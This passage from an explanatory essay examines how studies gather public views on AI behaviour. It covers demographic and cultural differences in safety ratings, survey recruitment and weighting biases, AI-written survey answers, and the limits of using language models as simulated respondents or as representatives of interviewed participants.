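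Groups did differ in how they reacted to particular content. In Pei and Jurgens's data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In D3CODE, there were signs that women rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive. Averaging over hundreds of comments would hide such a difference, because most contain no such slurs. The method also pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so a small difference may exist even where Maurer and colleagues find no clear one.

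In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured how much demographics and culture explain differences between raters. They analysed eight datasets, including PRISM, DICES and D3CODE, and modelled a separate baseline for each rater. Age, gender and (where available) ethnicity explained about 5% of the variance in these baselines on average. The cultural zone of the rater's country, a grouping from Inglehart and Welzel's work, explained about the same share. In six of the eight datasets, adding cultural zone improved predictions even when the model already included demographics.

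These figures concern only how harsh or lenient people are in general. People who are equally harsh overall can still disagree about a particular comment. If differences in general harshness made up a third of all the variance in ratings, the 5% explained by culture would be less than 2% of the total.

But Saakyan and colleagues also found that in most of the datasets with enough data, roughly 10% of items were ones that only one cultural group would probably consider unsafe. Their four broad groups combined traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. For example, all five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values flagged a hostile comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values did.

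Chance produces some of these cases, since an item could qualify with as few as three ratings per group. Suppose everyone in two groups has the same 30% chance of flagging an item, and five people from each group rate it. The item would meet the researchers' criterion for cultural sensitivity about 19% of the time. A stricter threshold lowered the overall rate from about 10% to 3%. The figure for DICES is more convincing, because each conversation had about 52 ratings and 13% still qualified. Some items surely are culturally sensitive, but 10% is a rough estimate of how many.

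People within a country also differ in their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard questionnaire about values, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups differ more by chance, so the 0.306 may overstate the differences within cultures. Participants' answers were also poor predictors of which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

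### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences in ratings matter to users only if they affect the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to prompts about gender. Each reply was rated on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety training so that some would be objectionable.

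Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did. But members of the same group often disagreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men.

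Ali and colleagues then trained pairs of models that differed only in whose ratings they learned from, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by 4.7 points, and training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by 3.4 points. (The paper's detailed results give 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.)

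A point here is one hundredth of a unit on GPT-4o-mini's scoring scale. Participants never saw the trained models, so the points don't measure whether liberals, for example, liked the model trained on liberals' ratings. The researchers call the differences improvements, but this treats GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness as the standard. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard may also have been closer to one group's than to another's. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could suit Black users better and still score lower.

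Some technical choices had larger effects. All of the following training methods made the models less toxic than they were before training:

| Choice | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 22.9 |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |
| Five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Three-point scale | 22.5 |
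| Two-point scale | 19.8 |

The paper's summary reports that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting, and that a five-point scale worked 22% better than a two-point one. These percentages are ratios, so they can't be compared with the demographic gaps of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points. In points, keeping every rating beat majority voting by 8.4, clearly more than any of the demographic gaps. The five-point scale beat the two-point scale by 4.4, about the same as the demographic gaps. The choice of training algorithm also made a large difference. When models were trained to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness together, one common algorithm cut toxicity by 15.9 points and another cut it by 2.0.

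The amount of data may explain part of this. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data. Still, a developer who recruits equal numbers of women and men and then uses majority votes could easily lose much of what the outvoted raters thought of each reply.

### Should researchers ask groups separately?

Pooling everyone's answers can hide a strong objection from a small group. Suppose 10% of users belong to a religious minority, and 80% of them find a certain kind of joke about their faith unacceptable, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 35% of users object, so a majority vote would allow the joke. A study that included 100 people from the minority and reported their answers separately would make the objection obvious.

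Group members may also know things that outsiders don't, as the African participants did when they spotted a misplaced hat or a dance described as a food. Separate sessions can bring out such knowledge even if the groups don't differ much on average. STELA's results, for example, are weak evidence that priorities differ between communities but still contain useful rules.

A developer might then wrongly treat the group as having a single view. In the example, one in five members of the minority doesn't object to the joke, and because the minority is small, most of the people who do object are outside it. The rule "this group finds such jokes unacceptable" omits both facts. The groups researchers report can also be too broad to be informative. The Moral Machine's Eastern cluster included both Japan and Pakistan, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that their four cultural groups also combine countries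 that differ substantially.

Researchers also have to decide whether to ask people for their own view or their community's. Yao and colleagues asked for both and got similar but not identical answers. If norms depend on what people expect of each other, as Bicchieri holds, both answers are relevant. A participant may not mind a chatbot discussing abortion with her daughter but believe that her neighbours would be appalled. She may be right, or she may be repeating a stereotype, and researchers can tell only by asking the neighbours for their own views.

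Group averages are least useful for predicting what an individual user wants. PRISM-X tested several ways of adapting a model to a person, without telling participants which model was which. A model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the unmodified model on a 100-point scale. Adapting the training to the individual added only another 1.5 points. Models given a description of the participant in their instructions scored 3.6 points lower than the unmodified model.

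Among these, versions that knew only the participant's demographics averaged 52, and those that also had a summary of the participant's earlier preferences averaged 59. Much of the lower score for models given a description of the participant came from their shorter replies, since participants tended to prefer longer ones. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that demographic descriptions mislead a model, but it provides no evidence that they help. Participants also found it much more acceptable for a system to learn from their explicit ratings and stated preferences (74 out of 100) than to infer their preferences from information such as demographics or chat history (53).

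This suggests choosing whom to ask by group, but basing decisions on individual answers. Maurer and colleagues recommend, for instance, that many women from different backgrounds rate texts containing slurs against women, while less contentious texts may need fewer raters. Researchers can report each group's average along with how much its members disagreed, and keep the individual answers so that others can group people differently.

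Suppose a study found that most churchgoers want a chatbot to mention religious counselling when someone asks about abortion. A developer could offer this as a setting to every user. Turning it on automatically for anyone who mentions going to church would impose it on churchgoers who don't want it and withhold it from other people who do.

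## How does recruitment shape the result?

Comparing groups is useful only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. Churchgoers who join an online panel and finish a survey about chatbots may differ from those who ignore the invitation, and they are likely to differ in their attitude to AI. The effects of recruitment are easy to confuse with those of the questions.

### Two lists of fears

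In late 2025, Anthropic asked two very different groups of people what worried them about AI. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer. In one week in December, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel.

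Claude users mentioned unreliability most often (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Among Americans in the survey, job loss came first (64%), ahead of depending on AI to think (56%) and misinformation (52%). The two studies differed in much more than their samples, so the gap in these figures doesn't establish that Claude users are much less afraid for their jobs than the public is.

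The interviewer first asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It then asked whether AI could be developed in ways that went against that vision or their values. Someone who has just wished for an AI that does her paperwork will naturally think of mistakes in the paperwork. Survey respondents instead saw a list of 20 harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who gave a rating above the lowest point as worried.

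People recognise a fear on a list much more easily than they think of it unprompted. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average. In the survey, three harms each worried more than half of respondents and the other 17 each worried at least a quarter, so respondents must have averaged about six worries or more.

The coding method also affected the results. When Claude classified people's answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% had mentioned unreliability. When it searched the whole interview for unreliability as a harm to good decisions, the figure was 37%.

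A rough calculation suggests that the difference in samples explains only a small part of the 42-point gap on jobs. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, 10 points less than in the whole survey. Among interviewees from North America, 24.6% raised jobs or the economy, 2 points more than in the whole interview study. The gap between these two groups of North American AI users is still 29 points. Claude volunteers may differ from other daily users, but the questions and how answers were coded probably account for most of the remaining gap.

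Both studies measured hopes and fears, which can inform norms but are not norms. A person who fears job loss might want chatbots to refuse some kinds of work, or might want the government to pay for retraining and leave chatbots alone. The interviews came closest to norms when people complained about how AI behaves. Of those interviewed, 11.7% thought it too restricted, and 10.8% thought it too agreeable or permissive. A developer would still have to ask the first group which restrictions they meant.

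### Claude users around the world

Overall, 67% of interviewees were more positive than negative about AI, and no country fell below 60%. People in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and much of Asia were more positive than people in Western Europe and North America. They were also less likely to mention jobs (18.2% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 24.6% in North America). About 18% of interviewees from sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, roughly double the North American share.

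People's concerns also varied by region. Gaps in AI governance came up more often in North America (18%) and Oceania (19%) than in the whole sample (15%). Western Europeans were especially likely to mention surveillance and privacy (17%), compared with only 7% of East Asians. East Asians were slightly more likely than average to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%) and about a loss of meaning (13%).

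People's hopes also differed by region. Interviewees in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business, often because they had no access to funding. Learning was the main hope of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% overall. Interviewees in East Asia were the most likely to hope for financial independence (15%), which some connected with a duty to support their parents.

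These differences are between Claude users, and the kind of person who uses Claude may vary by country. Where few people use AI, those who do are likely to be unusually enthusiastic about new technology. Anthropic mentions this as one possible reason for the optimism in poorer countries; another is that AI has not yet visibly entered many people's work there. Nigerian and Danish users could therefore differ because of who uses Claude in each country, even if Nigerians and Danes in general felt the same.

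The overall figures are not world averages either, because nearly half of the interviewees came from North America and Western Europe. Only about 2,000 (2.5%) came from sub-Saharan Africa, where around 15% of the world's people live. Anthropic first wrote that 67% of people globally view AI positively, but corrected the sentence the day after publication to refer to interviewees.

### One survey, different mixes

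The effect of recruitment is easier to see within the American survey, where everyone answered the same questions. Job loss worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of people who don't use AI at all. If a sample contains only these two groups, and u is the share of daily users, then

share worried about job loss = 54% × u + 70% × (1 − u) = 70% − 16 points × u

The figures for depending on AI to think were 46% among daily work users and 62% among people who never use AI at work. Treating the two comparison groups as the same gives these results:

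| Daily work users in the sample | Worried about job loss | Worried about dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| 25% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| 75% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 55.6% | 47.6% |

Job loss stays ahead by 8 points in every row, so the mix of users doesn't affect which fear is most common. But it does affect whether most people worry about dependency. A study that recruited through a chatbot's own website could report that only a minority do, while one that recruited by post would find that a clear majority do.

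A realistic mix for the United States is near the top of the table. According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of adults use chatbots every day and 51% don't use them. Without the people in between, daily users would make up about a third of the sample, and 65% of it would worry about job loss. This is approximate because Pew counted chatbot use for any purpose.

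AI users may be less worried than non-users because less worried people are more willing to use AI, so the gap doesn't prove that using it calms people's fears. About 6% of Americans use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and nearly two thirds of them describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains why they worry less. If so, the public won't necessarily become less worried as more people start using AI.

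Recruitment affects the answers to some questions more than others. These heavy users trusted AI companies more than the public did and were much less inclined to slow AI development down, so a sample made up mostly of them would have given a misleading answer about slowing it. The same sample would have been fairly accurate on regulation, because 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public, and their views on eight specific areas of policy were almost the same as everyone else's.

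### What weighting can correct

Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others', so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. In the simplest case,

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose graduates make up 40% of the public but 70% of a sample. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57, and everyone else gets 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. If 40% of graduates and 60% of other people want a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, support is 46% before weighting and 52% after. The weighted figure is right if the graduates in the sample resemble other graduates and the non-graduates resemble other non-graduates.

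That condition fails when people's views affect whether they join. Suppose instead that the sample has the right share of graduates, but three quarters of it is keen on AI and the rest wary, while the public is evenly split. If 40% of keen people and 70% of wary people want neutrality, the true figure is 55%, but the survey estimate is 47.5%. Weighting on education changes nothing if keen people are equally common among graduates and non-graduates.

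Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, found a real case of this. They asked 1,201 Germans on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, whether they would join a panel in which both people and AI models answer surveys. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 compared with 3.13 on average), but the two groups did not differ in education. Weighting the panel on education would therefore not correct its bias in favour of AI. The study only asked whether people would join in future. Everyone who answered had also already joined Prolific, so the people most averse to online surveys were missing from both groups.

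Correcting for only one trait can make a result less accurate. In the Anthropic survey, worry about job loss was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with at most a high school education, while daily work users were less worried than non-users. Suppose that being a graduate adds 10 points to a starting level of 60% and using AI daily subtracts 16. A public with 40% graduates and 20% daily users would average 60.8%. A sample with 70% graduates and 50% daily users would average 59%, because its two biases nearly cancel out. If use is equally common among graduates and non-graduates in the sample, weighting on education alone lowers the figure to 56%.

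Anthropic weighted its survey on state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity, but not on use of AI or attitude to technology. The weights match the whole resident population aged 16 and over, but everyone in the survey was online. In effect, the answers of 80-year-olds who take internet surveys also represent 80-year-olds who have never used the internet.

The published margin of error, ±0.6 percentage points, doesn't cover any of this bias. It describes how much the result might vary by chance if the same procedure recruited other people, but repeating the procedure would also repeat the bias. The margin does allow for uneven weights. Anthropic aimed for roughly 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population, so a Californian's answer has to count for far more than a Vermonter's. This weighting makes the margin wider than the about ±0.4 points that a simple random sample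 of the same size would have.

Researchers could also ask about attitudes to AI and weight on the answers, if they have reliable figures for those attitudes in the whole population. Such figures would usually come from a survey that selects people at random instead of relying on volunteers. Pew Research Center recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, which gives people who would never sign up for a survey website a chance of selection. It interviewed 189 of 5,119 respondents by telephone. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, however, its cumulative response rate was 3%.

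### People whom online studies don't reach

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten teams learned from testing ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for the behaviour of AI models in general. A developer could mistake this general support for approval of a particular rule.

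Most of the teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, the gap between people with good internet access and people without it. Weighting can't solve this problem if nobody without internet access takes part, because there are no answers from that group to count for more. One team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creatives for information about their work and backgrounds. Payment may persuade people who are short of time or suspicious of technology companies, but it doesn't help those who can't get online.

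Language can exclude people even after researchers have recruited them. The Philippine news organisation Rappler held discussions online and in person, which reduced its reliance on the internet. But the available speech recognition tools made it difficult to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages of the Philippines. Participants could therefore have little effect on the result if the software transcribed their words incorrectly.

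Language requirements have varied widely in studies since then. OpenAI's 2025 participants had to read English, and Romberg's had to be fluent in German, which leaves out many recent immigrants. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish. Anthropic's interviews in 70 languages removed most of the language barrier but required a Claude account, which excluded people who avoid AI. Their views matter for questions such as what a hospital's chatbot should tell patients, because they may have to use the chatbot anyway.

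### Answers that AI wrote

Even a well-chosen sample is of little use if participants let a chatbot answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked Americans in mid-2025 how drone operators should handle people's data, and recorded when participants copied or pasted text. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted answers from elsewhere, pasted every written answer, or admitted to using AI. In the standard five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older website for paid online tasks.

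The flagged answers were longer (typically 31 words compared with 12), covered more themes and resembled each other more. The norms they expressed also differed. People who wrote their own answers wanted operators to delete their data 29.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for suspected AI answers. If those rates held everywhere, measured support for deletion would be 28% in a survey with 8% AI answers and 14% in one with 83.7%. A researcher could easily read the lower figure as public indifference.

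Flagged participants also answered most of the multiple-choice questions on opinions and experience differently, and were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether AI had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked carelessly. Careless clicking seems likely for some, since only 67.4% passed a reading check that current chatbots pass easily.

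Other estimates for Prolific are similarly low. In Romberg's study, 6% of participants said they used AI to write or choose answers in their work on the site. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for surveys completed by an AI system with no person involved. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked automated, compared with around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. These figures should be lower than Xu and Malkin's because they leave out people who paste in a chatbot's answers themselves.

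Prolific funded that study and supplied the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can pass as a survey respondent, objected that outsiders can't check the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI respondents overstate the evidence of real contamination, but two of them have worked for or advised Prolific. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported finding some written by AI.

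Preventing participants from using AI can be harder than detecting it. When Xu and Malkin politely asked participants on Prolific not to use AI, the number they flagged fell from four to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in answer to open questions. Written statements and rubrics are most exposed to this problem because participants have to produce the kind of text that chatbots write quickly.

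### Inventing a respondent

Researchers may be tempted to have a language model answer in place of people who are hard to reach. They describe such a person to the model, for example a 70-year-old farmer in Mindanao, and ask how that person would want a chatbot to behave.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people, four models and 16 American identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each identity, they compared a model's answers with those of people who had it and those of outsiders writing about the group or imitating its members.

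The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' answers than to the group's own, especially for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 played someone with impaired vision, it linked the person's opinion on immigration to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A developer who asked such a model what blind users want from a chatbot might get what a sighted person thinks they want.

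The models' answers for each group also varied less than real people's. In 100 answers to the same question, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions. A simulated survey could therefore make a community appear to agree on a norm when its members are divided.

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to how models learn. Most online text doesn't state who wrote it, and when a text mentions blind people, the writer is often not blind. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours the most common view. Giving the model a name typical of a group instead of the group's label made its answers more like those of Black participants, but differences remained. When randomness was raised enough for the model's wording to vary as much as people's, it produced gibberish. The problems were much weaker when the task was to judge whether a message was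 offensive.

The models in this study date from 2023. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four newer models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey about AI and work, then compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Several models reproduced much of the ordering of age and education groups on general attitudes to AI. They did worse on particular uses of AI at work, and ordinary statistical methods trained on real answers predicted individuals' answers better than the models did.

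Ranking the groups correctly may be enough for purposes such as trying out a questionnaire or deciding which groups to recruit more of, but it isn't enough for adopting a rule. If 45% of older people and 55% of younger people want a chatbot to give medical advice, a model that puts both figures 10 points too high still ranks the groups correctly, but it wrongly shows that most older people want this. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues could discover such errors only because they had the real answers.

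Simulation is least reliable for the people researchers most want to simulate, those whom surveys fail to reach. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so those people have written almost none of the text that models learn from. A farmer in Mindanao may be missing from both the survey and the training data because he has never been online.

### Representing someone who was interviewed

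An AI system can also speak for a real person after asking what she thinks. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans, sampled with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and politics. Participants helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

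Each participant tried three processes in random order, on different topics. In one, they joined a text discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, using their interview and four invented ones.

Participants were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves (7.6 out of 10), less so with an agent (6.9) and least with the single model (6.1). According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and speaking for oneself. This figure matches the effect sizes from one questionnaire, but on the other two measures of satisfaction, agents closed about 58% and 40% of the gap. On fairness, agents did nearly as well as speaking for oneself.

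Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. Some disliked having no way to step in, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People who took part directly could hear arguments that might change their minds, and they changed their own budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for those with agents.

Anthis and colleagues measured what gave an agent more influence in almost 6,000 further discussions, which used invented people instead of participants. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four other models. None of these factors reflects how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. A participant who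 knows how to instruct an agent could gain the kind of advantage that confident speakers have in a focus group.

Recruitment also affects how much participants like this method. Participants who had used AI more or felt more positive about it were more satisfied with all three processes. A trial among volunteers from a chatbot's website would probably overstate how acceptable the public finds AI representatives.

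In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) doubts that language models can stand in for missing perspectives in a discussion. The paper analyses 1,980 trials with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In the trials with a discussion, the agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well. But their initial opinions were only about a third as far apart as people's. During discussion, people's opinions moved closer together, while the agents' stayed about as far apart as before or moved slightly further apart.

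Part of this lack of variety comes from the set-up. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness in their choice of words, so similar answers were likely. Groups that mixed models varied more, but only about half as much as people.

Flechtner also gave agents distinct sets of values, based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. The agents then started with opinions further apart than people's, but their discussions still differed from those in the human assemblies, where people came to agree more about the relevant considerations and even more about which policies to choose. The agents came to agree more only about the considerations. This was a small pilot of 60 discussions, and nobody had interviewed the people the agents were supposed to represent, so it is weaker evidence against agents like those of Anthis and colleagues.

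If an agent misstates the views of someone it has interviewed, that person can read the transcript, object and withdraw. This is the important difference between such an agent and an invented persona, such as a farmer, because the real farmers the persona is supposed to resemble may never hear about the study. But an agent of the first kind can represent only people whom researchers have already recruited, so it lets them take part in more discussions without bringing in anyone new.

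An agent that represents a real participant can also end up simulating a respondent during a discussion. Suppose a participant tells her agent that a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion, and another agent asks whether that applies to a user who is in danger. If the interview didn't cover this, her agent has to guess what she would say. In the study by Su and colleagues, an hour-long interview barely helped a language model predict people's answers to new dilemmas. The agent could instead leave the question open, ask her about it, and record which of its statements she has approved.
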